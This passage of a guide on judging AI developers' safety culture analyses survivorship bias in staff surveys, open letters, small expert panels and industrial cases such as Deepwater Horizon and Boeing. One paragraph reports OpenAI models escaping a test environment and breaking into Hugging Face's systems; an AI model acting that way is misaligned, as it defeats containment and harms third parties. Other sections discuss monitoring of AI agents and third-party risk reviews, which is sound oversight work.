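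The assessor should choose the method and the range of assumptions to try before seeing the results, so that nobody can pick the correction that gives the most flattering score. If the company can count its leavers, the assessor should start with worst-case bounds. A claim that holds at both ends of the bounds needs no further correction. If the claim doesn't hold at both ends, the assessor should try to get answers from more leavers and silent stayers, and use weights or a model only for the people they still can't reach.

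## Reading employee votes, open letters and staff panels

Weights and bounds both require a list of everyone the assessor tried to reach. Some of the best-known evidence of staff opinion at AI developers has no such list, including open letters, employee votes and small staff panels that judge a new model. Before relying on this evidence, an assessor should find out who could take part, who had already left, what people stood to lose by signing or refusing, and which conclusions the result can support.

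### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

OpenAI's board fired Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the three directors still holding out resigned and reversed the decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The journalist Kara Swisher had earlier reported 505 signatures from 700 staff, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). OpenAI employees then posted totals of about 650 and 730, which The Decoder (2023) relayed. Swisher's staff figure was probably too low. If the company had 770 employees, 505 signatures would be 66% of them, not 72%.

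About 240 people therefore signed after most of their colleagues already had. By Monday night only 23 employees had not signed. Anyone with a staff directory could identify them, and if the letter succeeded they would be working for Altman again. Some employees felt pressured to sign, according to Wccftech, a technology site relaying interviews by Business Insider.

Losing Altman could also cost employees a lot of money. Thrive Capital and possibly other investors had offered to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to close in early December, and Fortune (2023) called it "as good as dead" without Altman. One employee said that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*.

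The signatures are not good evidence of how many people would have resigned. CBS News' *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to quit unless Sam Altman is reinstated* reports that the signatories said Microsoft had assured them of jobs. But the offer was only verbal, and a current employee told Business Insider that nobody wanted to work at Microsoft. A former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Altman came back, so nobody had to carry it out.

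At least two signatories reportedly had doubts about Altman. Ilya Sutskever, a board member, had helped to remove him, then signed the letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, also signed. In *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, Nolan (2025) repeats Karen Hao's reporting that Murati told staff in 2023 she didn't feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". Sutskever reportedly said that Altman shouldn't "have the finger on the button". Both have since left OpenAI.

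The 97% signing rate doesn't measure approval of how the company handles risk. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees are critical of how it handles risk, and 970 employees sign a similar letter. Even if all 30 who don't sign are critics, 270 critics have signed.

The letter also couldn't include people who had left before the crisis. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president for research, and Daniela Amodei, its vice-president for safety and policy, left in 2020 and later criticised Altman. Quoting the 97% as the verdict of the people who had worked with Altman leaves out these former colleagues.

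The letter did not predict the departures that followed. By Kokotajlo's approximate count, 14 of the 30 people working on long-term risk had left by the summer of 2024. If all 30 were at OpenAI in November 2023 and signed at the same rate as everyone else, only one of them did not sign, so at least 13 of the 14 who left had signed. But the 23 employees who did not sign could also have included all 14. An assessor with the full list of signatories could check which is closer to the truth.

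The letter shows that nearly everyone at OpenAI was willing to be seen demanding Altman's return when the alternative was the company breaking up. It is weak evidence about safety, partly because employees couldn't weigh the board's reasons for firing Altman. They complained in the letter that the board had not clearly explained those reasons.

### Secret ballots

A secret ballot removes much of the pressure to conform, because nobody can tell who voted no. But it still excludes people who have left. If all 855 remaining employees in the earlier example vote on a motion of confidence, it passes with 73.7%, the same as the survey score.

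Turnout and eligibility can change the result much more than departures do. If 60% of the approvers and 80% of the critics vote, the motion gets 67.7%. If only union members can vote, and the union has 100 approvers and 90 critics, the motion gets 52.6%. So an assessor who cites a staff or union vote should give the number of people eligible, the turnout and the exact wording of the motion. The wording matters especially for a vote on military contracts, because an engineer can object to weapons work and still think the company tests its models carefully.

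### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, employees of several AI developers published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automating AI research could speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that development, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

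On 28 July, the GitHub user akrolsmir posted a copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 work at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 elsewhere. The total kept growing, and Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reports more than 1,290, so any signing rate should include the date of the count.

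Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), so its 533 signatories were about 10% of its staff. The rate in July was probably a little higher because the company was smaller then. If the whole company grew as fast as its research and engineering staff, it had about 4,500 employees when the letter came out, and 12% of them signed. The denominator should be the whole staff because the Anthropic signatories include a recruiter and an account executive. If researchers were more likely to sign than salespeople, the rate among researchers was above 12%.

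OpenAI's 330 signatures would represent 10% of its staff, the same rate as Anthropic's, if it had about 3,300 employees, and 5% if it had 6,600. Rates for Google and Meta would be tiny and mean little, because most of their employees don't work on advanced AI. An assessor also can't assume that only the AI divisions took part, because the list includes a software engineer from Meta's Reality Labs and a security executive from Google Cloud. Anthropic's higher number of signatures (533, compared with Google's 191) therefore doesn't show that its researchers are more worried than Google's.

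A signing rate is a minimum for public support. At least 10% of Anthropic's staff were willing to sign the letter, by name or anonymously. The rest may include people who disagreed, people who agreed but never sign letters, and people who hadn't seen the letter. Even if every signatory agreed with the request, the share of all staff who agreed could be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

An assessor could narrow that range by questioning a random sample of people who didn't sign. If 60 of 100 non-signers at Anthropic said they agreed with the request, estimated support among the whole staff would be 64% (the 10% who signed plus 60% of the remaining 90%), give or take about 9 points.

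Signing in 2026 was probably safer than refusing had been in 2023. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Signing a letter that one's employer has endorsed is hardly dissent, and some employees may have signed to please their managers. If Google and Meta did not endorse it, their employees took a greater risk by signing, which is another reason not to compare the companies' signature totals.

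Refusing to sign was also safe, because about nine in ten of Anthropic's staff did not sign. Signatures given under so little pressure are better evidence of what people think than the last 240 signatures on the OpenAI letter. Nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, so some people still saw a risk in signing or valued their privacy.

The letter's timing probably also increased the number of signatures. It followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes widespread alarm inside and outside the companies. The same request might have attracted fewer signatures a month earlier, even if employees' general opinions of their employers had been the same.

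### What the signatories believed

The 70 public comments on the list show how much the signers' opinions varied. Jeremy Hadfield, at Anthropic, didn't think the pace of development was dangerous yet but wanted the option of slowing down. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager there, called building machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, thought deliberate pacing was a potentially extreme measure that might never be needed. Joseph Krisciunas, at OpenAI, gave "a bit of a conflicted endorsement", citing worries about how governments might use the technology.

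None of those four comments shows whether the writer approves of how their own employer handles risk. Swante Scholz, at Google, came closer, writing "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". Counting all 1,134 signatories as critics of their employers would mean counting Amodei as a critic of Anthropic. The comments are also a selected sample, because only 6% of signatories left one.

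Still, the letter is good evidence that not everyone who worries about AI has left these companies. Its signatories include people in charge of safety, such as Anca Dragan at Google, Saachi Jain at OpenAI and Summer Yue at Meta. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams "have to sprint to prevent new risks to society every few months". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Outside the safety teams, David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every path that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

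The presence of worried employees doesn't show that they stay as long as others. In the 1,000-person example, critics leave faster than approvers, but the 225 critics who remain after a year could still produce a long list of signatures.

Two of the signatories have since resigned. Jacob Coxon, who signed as an Anthropic employee, left in September, and David Robinson, who signed as a member of OpenAI's safety systems team, left in October. A reader of the July list would have counted both as worried employees who stayed.

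The list also counts people under their latest employer. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and publicly criticised its priorities, and his signature counts towards Anthropic's total. When a worried researcher moves from one developer to another, the first loses a likely signatory and the second gains one, even if neither company has changed how it handles risk. Someone who leaves the industry disappears from the count, because the organisers presented the letter as a statement by employees.

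An assessor could use the list to study future departures. Even if all 267 anonymous signatories worked at Anthropic, at least 266 of the company's 533 signatories would be named. At annual turnover of 11%, which SignalFire's old figures imply for Anthropic, about 29 of them would leave within a year. More than about 40 departures would be hard to explain by chance. The assessor would still need to compare signatories with colleagues in similar jobs who didn't sign, because turnover may have changed since SignalFire measured it. The test would show whether signatories were leaving faster, but not whether critics of Anthropic were.

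### Sixteen employees and a new model

In February 2026, Anthropic used the opinions of a much smaller group of staff to help decide how dangerous a model was. Its risk report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined that argument in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because models had become too good at most of its autonomy tests for the results to be informative.

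The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven people chose the most sceptical answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five gave other answers. Anthropic then contacted the five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

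However, one of the five never directly answered the question in the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that a missing answer doesn't count as a negative answer.

| Way of counting | Answered "unlikely" | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 5 |
| After the follow-up, as Anthropic reported them | 16 | 0 |
| After the follow-up, as METR counts them | 15 | 1 |

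METR treated the miscount as a significant issue in its original review and dropped it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. It had other objections to the survey:

- A person who thought there was a 1% chance and a person who thought there was a 49% chance had to give the same answer. METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people write in a percentage.
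- METR's own experiments had made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work, and especially how much more a model could do with better tools.
- The introduction told respondents that the survey was one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" ASL-4, a capability level for which Anthropic requires stronger safeguards. The heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
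- Sixteen people is a small sample.

METR considered the first two significant and the others minor. It also objected to Anthropic's conclusion from the survey, because AI could speed up research dramatically by running all the experiments while people still chose the direction. A model that couldn't replace a junior researcher might therefore still be dangerous.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of science. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the survey and the rest of the report's evidence. An assessor should judge the survey separately from the conclusion, since a correct conclusion doesn't show that the survey was good.

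### How selection can affect a small panel

Five of the 16 people gave answers that implied more risk, and Anthropic followed up only with them. METR saw summaries of those conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, so it called this a minor issue. But one-sided follow-up lowers the number of higher-risk answers even without pressure. Suppose 20% of people change their answer when questioned, whichever answer they gave first. Questioning only the five would leave four higher-risk answers on average. Questioning all 16 would also add about two from the other eleven, for a total of about six.

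The follow-up messages also show that the answers were not anonymous. An employee who said the model could replace a researcher gave the company a reason to impose stricter safeguards on its newest product, and had to defend that answer to a colleague.

With so few people, chance also affects the results. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random from its researchers, five of 16 giving such answers would be consistent with anywhere from 14% to 56% of all its researchers doing so. If 17% of its researchers thought the model met the threshold, a random panel of 16 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

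The participants were probably not selected at random. METR asked Anthropic to describe better what access they had to the model and for how long, which affects what they could know. The bias could go in either direction, since enthusiastic users might overrate the model, while experts in unusually difficult work might underrate how well it works for everyone else.

Departures could also bias the panel. Coxon resigned partly over the prospect of AI building better AI. If people who expect that soon are more likely to leave, a panel of current staff will contain too few of them. If two of the five had left before the survey, the first count would have been three of 14 (21%) instead of five of 16 (31%). The assessor couldn't correct this by interviewing former employees, because they wouldn't have used the new model. The best available check is whether people who gave high estimates on earlier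 panels have since left at a higher rate than other panelists.

In a group this small, one person can also change the average noticeably. The same 16 employees reported that the model had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%, according to SmarterX (2026). Without the person who reported 700%, the mean would be about 115%.

Rapid hiring makes it hard to compare one panel with the next. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that the median Anthropic employee has been there for about nine months. If so, about half the people who worked there in November 2026 joined after the risk report came out in February. A new panel might give different answers because it had different members.

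If 15 researchers on a panel about a model's abilities think it can't do their job, and another has watched it do so, that researcher's answer may be the most important. Anthropic could reduce the problems above by drawing the panel at random from everyone who has used the model for a set period and publishing how many people declined to take part. It should also publish the first answers beside the revised ones, with the reasons for each change.

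### What Anthropic has done since

The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to the threshold for automated AI research in the company's safety policy. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company acknowledged in that report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* contains figures, which the company has begun to publish, on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Such figures depend less on who is on a panel, although the company still chooses what to measure.

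Outsiders have also gained more access. When METR reviewed the February report, Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review, but it didn't, and it removed nothing. 春夏冬 (2026) reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors, with no veto over their published analysis.

With the wider access, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. It published this view in November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Readers can't fully check that judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration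 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Outside assessors can also depend on a few employees. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of the team that tracks AI's contribution to research. METR also ran a few tests of its own. An assessor that interviews only one employee should say who chose that person, since it may have been the company.

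## Checking the result against conduct and outcomes

Hearing from everyone who left would give a better estimate of what the workforce thought, but the workforce can be wrong. Most of the evidence on whether good survey scores correlate with safe conduct comes from industries where injuries are frequent enough to measure.

### Safety climate and injuries

*How it safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) reports that several meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, have found safety climate to be "a robust predictor of safety outcomes". One of the meta-analyses it cites, *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010), pooled 11 results covering 448 work groups, sites and organisations, and found a fairly weak link. The correlation between a group's climate score and its later injuries was −0.24, on a scale where −1 would be a perfect link and 0 none. Climate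 therefore accounted for about 6% of the variation in injuries (the square of the correlation). The link also differed a lot between settings, with a plausible range from −0.65 to +0.18, so in some workplaces a better score may not have gone with fewer injuries.

Injuries also predicted later climate scores, with a correlation of −0.29, presumably because people who have seen a colleague hurt think less of their employer's precautions. Beus and colleagues call the difference between this correlation and the one for later injuries very small. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke found a stronger correlation with later injuries (−0.33) than with earlier ones (−0.22), but it mixed individuals' scores with those of groups. Either way, a high score partly reflects a year without injuries, which may have been luck.

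The link between safety scores and later injuries was weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, and the length of the period explained 39% of the differences between studies. Beus and colleagues suggest that new technology, new procedures or changes in personnel during that time may weaken the link. At an AI developer where more than half the staff are new after a year, last year's score may not predict much.

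Some questions predicted injuries better than others. Staff's view of how committed management was to safety had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries, and it was the only topic whose plausible range (−0.41 to −0.18) excluded zero. Questions about job hazards made the link with past injuries look stronger than it was, because some jobs are dangerous however well they are managed.

Injury counts are also incomplete. Beus and colleagues cite an audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of American workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly for fear of discipline. *Association between safety climate, safety participation, safety compliance, and occupational injuries*, a study of building workers in Ethiopia, warns of the healthy worker effect, since injured workers may have left before the survey.

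This evidence does not show that safety climate scores predict disasters. The correlation between safety climate measured earlier and injuries that needed more than first aid was only −0.08. That figure came from two results covering 50 groups, which is too few to show that the link is weaker for these injuries. There are too few AI developers, and their serious accidents are too rare, for anyone to repeat the analysis on them.

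### The survey on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, and the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people. Transocean owned the rig and employed most of the crew. Five weeks earlier, two inspectors from Lloyd's Register, a risk management company, had spent several days on board. They interviewed at least 40 Transocean workers, individually and in focus groups, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by the law firm Parker Waichman. Transocean had commissioned the review of its North American operations after four fatal accidents.

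The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) quotes the reviewers' judgment that the rig's safety culture was "robust, largely fair, and inclusive". Almost everyone in the crew felt able to raise safety concerns and expected action if the rig's own managers could fix the problem. But the crew thought they had little influence over decisions made higher up in the company.

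A much worse result in the same review was that about 54% of the Deepwater Horizon's workers feared reprisals for reporting problems, compared with 43% across the four rigs surveyed, according to Energy Voice. If the 54% came from about 40 people, its margin of error is about 15 points, so it doesn't show that this rig was worse than the others. But it is hard to reconcile with the praise for trust. Most likely, people were answering about different things. The Bend Bulletin's *Workers on doomed rig voiced concern on safety* (2010) describes the fear as being about reporting "mistakes or other problems". A worker who is willing to point out a loose railing may still hide having forgotten to close a valve.

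Crew members also complained to Lloyd's Register about the rig's maintenance. They said that the company brought in new computer systems before anyone understood the old ones, and that equipment might become unreliable because the rig had never been in dry dock, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011). The complaints were reasonable, but the investigators found no reason to think that maintenance had contributed to the blowout, except possibly maintenance of the blowout preventer, the device meant to seal the well. The cement at the bottom of the well had failed, and BP and Transocean staff misread a pressure test that showed the leak.

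Lloyd's Register also made a finding closer to the cause, that Transocean promoted many crew members and supervisors before they had enough experience to appreciate hazards. The Commission's investigators later concluded that Transocean had not adequately trained its employees to detect oil or gas entering a well.

So the review did pick up warnings, but its overall verdict was favourable, for at least three reasons.

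The crew of the Deepwater Horizon judged the rig's safety by its lost-time injuries, meaning injuries that keep someone off work. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board points out that this measures personal safety and gives little indication of the risk of a major accident. On the day of the blowout, managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig, partly to recognise its high performance. An AI developer's staff could make a similar mistake if they judged its safety by how rarely its chatbot offends someone, when the worst risk comes from a model escaping its test environment.

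The Deepwater Horizon crew also lacked information. In December 2009, a Transocean crew in the North Sea ran the same kind of pressure test on a well and judged it successful, but gas then entered the pipe above the well. Transocean wrote up the lessons in an advisory on 14 April 2010 but sent it only to North Sea staff. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill found no evidence that anyone on the Deepwater Horizon saw it. Even an honest crew could not have told an interviewer that the company had failed to pass on a warning they had never heard about.

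Finally, the review covered only Transocean's staff, too narrow a group for judging the whole operation. Only 79 of the 126 people on board on the day of the explosion worked for Transocean. BP's supervisors on the rig accepted the mistaken reading of the pressure test, and BP's engineers on shore had not told them how likely the cement was to fail. A survey of Transocean's staff could be accurate about them and still miss both groups. A survey at an AI developer could have a similar gap if it covers employees but not the contractors who test the models or the cloud company that runs them.

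On the Deepwater Horizon, the assessor summarised mixed answers too kindly and asked people about risks they could not see. These two faults are enough to explain the favourable verdict, even if no discontented workers had left. More than half the crew still feared reprisals, so the discontented had not all gone, and no published figures compare the opinions of people who left the rig with those of people who stayed. The evidence therefore does not support citing the rig as a case of survivorship bias.

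Other assessors had used different evidence. In 2009, before the explosion, British inspectors visited four of Transocean's North Sea rigs and found many strengths, but also a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance", according to SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs*. The US Coast Guard, which had the benefit of hindsight, later blamed Transocean's "poor safety culture", citing poor maintenance, inadequate training and bypassed alarms, as reported in *US Coast Guard slams Transocean* (2011).

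An assessment that BP commissioned after the blowout still concluded that the company had "succeeded in creating a well elaborated safety culture". The Chemical Safety Board objected that the assessor had looked at BP's policies and its efforts to learn from accidents, but not at whether anyone had followed those policies on this well.

### The expert panel on Boeing

In February 2024, an expert panel criticised Boeing's safety culture. Congress had ordered the panel's review after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The panel could compare several kinds of evidence: its report lists more than 4,000 pages of company documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews.

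The panel that reviewed Boeing found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Boeing's documents described a good safety culture, but many employees could not explain how it applied to their work, and some doubted that the reporting system would protect them from retaliation. A company-wide average could hide such a gap.

Some Boeing employees check designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, so they may have to tell their own employer that an aircraft doesn't comply with the rules. Boeing had reorganised their management to make interference harder. The panel considered this an improvement but said it still left room for retaliation through salaries and the rankings that decide who is laid off first. A manager who ranked objectors low could remove them in the next round of cuts, and the next survey would then miss them. The panel identified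 this opportunity but did not count how often managers used it. No public figures show whether Boeing's critics left faster than its other staff, so it is unknown whether departures made the company's survey results look better.

### Measures that depend less on who remains

An assessor can also look at records of what the company did. These don't rely on current opinion, but each of the obvious measures can mislead.

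Survivorship bias also affects the average time a company takes to resolve internal safety reports, because the average leaves out reports that are still open. Suppose staff submit 40 reports in a year. The company closes 30 of them in ten days each, and the other ten are still open at the end of the year. Its average resolution time is ten days. A better measure is the share of all reports opened in a given quarter that are still open after 90 days.

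A company can also close cases fast by rejecting reports quickly or by closing a case when the person who raised it resigns. The assessor should therefore ask the people who made the reports, including those who have left, what happened. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, only OpenAI got full marks for promising to acknowledge a report within seven days and to give feedback within three months. An assessor can check whether a company keeps such a promise.

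A company that has never delayed or changed a launch because somebody objected may settle problems early, or its staff may be afraid to object. Departures can also distort the share of objections a company acts on. Suppose staff raise 20 objections in one year and the company acts on five, or 25%. Several of the most persistent objectors then leave, and the next year the company acts on four of eight objections, or 50%. It could report that it had become twice as responsive, even though it acted on fewer objections.

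Changes can also add risk, as some did when BP repeatedly revised its procedure for temporarily sealing the Macondo well in the eight days before the blowout. An assessor should ask for a list of objections with the decision, reason and date for each, and read the ones the company overruled. The assessor could also check whether a delay the company attributed to safety coincided with a shortage of computing power or a rival's launch.

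**Safety staff as a share of headcount.** If a company with 100 safety staff out of 1,000 grows to 150 out of 2,000, the share falls from 10% to 7.5%, even though the company has added 50 safety staff and most of the other recruits may be in sales. The share can also rise misleadingly if the company starts counting its spam filtering team as safety staff. A team of 30 that replaces 14 experienced critics with 14 newcomers has the same headcount as before. Job descriptions, a fixed definition of safety work, the team's share of computing power and a list of the decisions it can block would help an assessor interpret the number.

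Keeping every member of a safety team is only weak evidence that they approve of how the company handles risk, although losing half of them is a warning. Suppose none of a team's 30 members leaves in a year, but 20 of them disagree with the company's approach and stay because they hold shares that will be worth millions when they vest. Retention is 100%, while approval is only 33%. High pay reduces survivorship bias here by keeping critics at the company, where a survey can reach them, but it may also make them less willing to be frank. Low retention can mislead too, because rivals, governments and non-profit groups all want to hire people with this experience. Retention is most useful when the company can break it down by people's earlier survey answers and counts transfers out of the team as losses.

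Executive pay is another sign of a company's priorities. The Chemical Safety Board criticised BP and Transocean for bonus schemes that gave little weight to preventing major accidents. But tying bonuses to any of the four measures above would give managers a reason to reclassify reports or rename teams.

### Ratings by outsiders

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, has seven outside experts grade companies on 37 indicators. One of the indicators is reporting culture, meaning whether employees can raise safety concerns without fear and expect somebody to act. The evidence for it includes

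- past whistleblowing cases
- the use of non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements
- how leaders talk about internal critics
- outside evidence on whether staff feel safe to speak
- leaks of safety information
- departures linked to how the company governs safety

The institute counts recent evidence double. Its design is better than that of the survey indicator in Measure 8.3 of the European code, which mentions only staff, because it includes departures. But the institute can count only departures that become public, and it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before Coxon and Robinson resigned.

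Its notes on best practice also set a benchmark of at least one anonymised survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear", and no credible retaliation cases in the past 24 months. The benchmark doesn't specify a response rate or require a count of leavers. Suppose 680 of a company's 1,000 staff agree with the statement, just short of the threshold. If 10% of those 680 and 25% of the other 320 leave in the next year, 612 of the remaining 852 agree, or 72%, and the company meets the 70% threshold even though no one has become less afraid.

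The wording of a survey question matters at least as much. On the Deepwater Horizon, almost everyone said they could raise safety concerns, which would have met a 70% threshold. But 54% feared reprisals for reporting problems, so at most 46% could have said they had no such fear. The rig could have passed or failed five weeks before the blowout, depending on which answer a rater used.

A reader also can't tell how much reporting culture affected a company's grade. Reporting culture is one of four indicators in the governance category, and reviewers chose their own weights and gave one grade for the whole category. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. The institute admits that its focus on practices it can document "may undervalue" safety culture. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, it found no public record of whistleblowing or retaliation, which might mean that nothing happened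 or that nobody felt able to talk.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* adds that several of the reviewers are known for their concern about advanced AI, and that only five of the nine companies answered the institute's questionnaire. Not answering can lower a company's score, because the institute gives zero for any feature of a whistleblowing policy that it has no information about. A low grade may therefore reflect secrecy more than bad conduct, although an assessor can reasonably mark a company down for secrecy too.

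Some raters look only at documents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54%.

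Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a documented commitment may not reflect what a company does, and that they scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were. Transocean, for example, had rigorous corporate risk management policies that would have helped its score in a similar exercise, but it did not apply them on the Deepwater Horizon. A framework that mentions an employee survey should earn credit for safety culture only if the survey is about safety culture. A survey that asks engineers to forecast AI progress may be useful for planning, but it can't show whether they feel free to object to a launch.

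### What audits will cover

Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers of advanced AI to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Illinois is the first American state to require this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law could give outsiders access to records that companies have so far kept private, but it will probably affect the assessment of safety culture only indirectly.

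The whistleblower duties are the part of SB 315 that comes closest to addressing safety culture. They don't include surveying staff or counting departures, so an auditor could confirm that a company meets them without finding out whether employees trust the reporting channel or whether those who used it later left.

California's SB 53 has no audit requirement like the one in Illinois, but it makes large developers publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Many frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, which makes a breach hard to prove. If a company promised in its framework to survey staff every year and publish separate results for stayers, leavers and hires, an auditor could verify whether it had done so,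 but companies have no obvious incentive to make that promise.

The European code doesn't oblige anyone to test a survey for survivorship bias either. For now, that is left to whoever reads the results.

### Questions to ask about someone else's assessment

1. Who received the survey, and whose opinions does the score claim to describe?
2. How many people answered, and would the claim still hold if everyone else disagreed?
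3. How many people have left since the last survey, and how had they answered it?
4. Did the people present at both surveys change their minds?
5. What exactly did the survey ask, and about which risks?
6. What happened after the most serious objections?
7. Who chose the assessor, and what could the company remove from the report?

Suppose an AI developer reports that 82% of its staff approve of how it handles risk, up from 76% a year ago. An independent firm ran the survey, and 74% of staff answered. The company resolves safety reports in nine days on average, and 95% of its safety team stayed.

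"Staff" here means the company's 1,600 current employees, of whom 1,184 answered and 971 approved. Even if all 416 who didn't answer disapproved, the score would be 61%, so most current employees do approve. The claimed rise from 76% is much less certain, because it depends on what those 416 think.

At the reader's request, the company provides more figures. It had 1,200 staff at the first survey, of whom 180 have left, and it has hired 580 since. Approval among stayers was 77% in both years. Among leavers it had been 70%, and among hires it is 91%. If the people who answered are typical of each group, departures raised overall approval by 0.15 × (77 − 70), or about one point, and hiring raised it by 0.36 × (91 − 77), or about five. Critics were somewhat more likely to leave, but most of the rise came from recruiting people who already approved or who came to approve within months. The company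 has no grounds for saying that its staff think better of it than they did.

The survey asked whether "the company handles risk well", which some people may have taken to mean data protection and others dangerous models. The nine-day average leaves out three reports that are still open, all about the same launch, which went ahead on schedule. Two of the safety team's 40 members left, and most of the others have shares that vest in the spring. None of this proves the company is reckless, but the open reports deserve more attention than anything in the published summary.

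The company chose the independent firm and had the right to approve the final text. A careful reader would ask for the full questionnaire and results, including any questions the summary left out. Without them, the safest claim to repeat is that at least 61% of current employees told the firm they approved.
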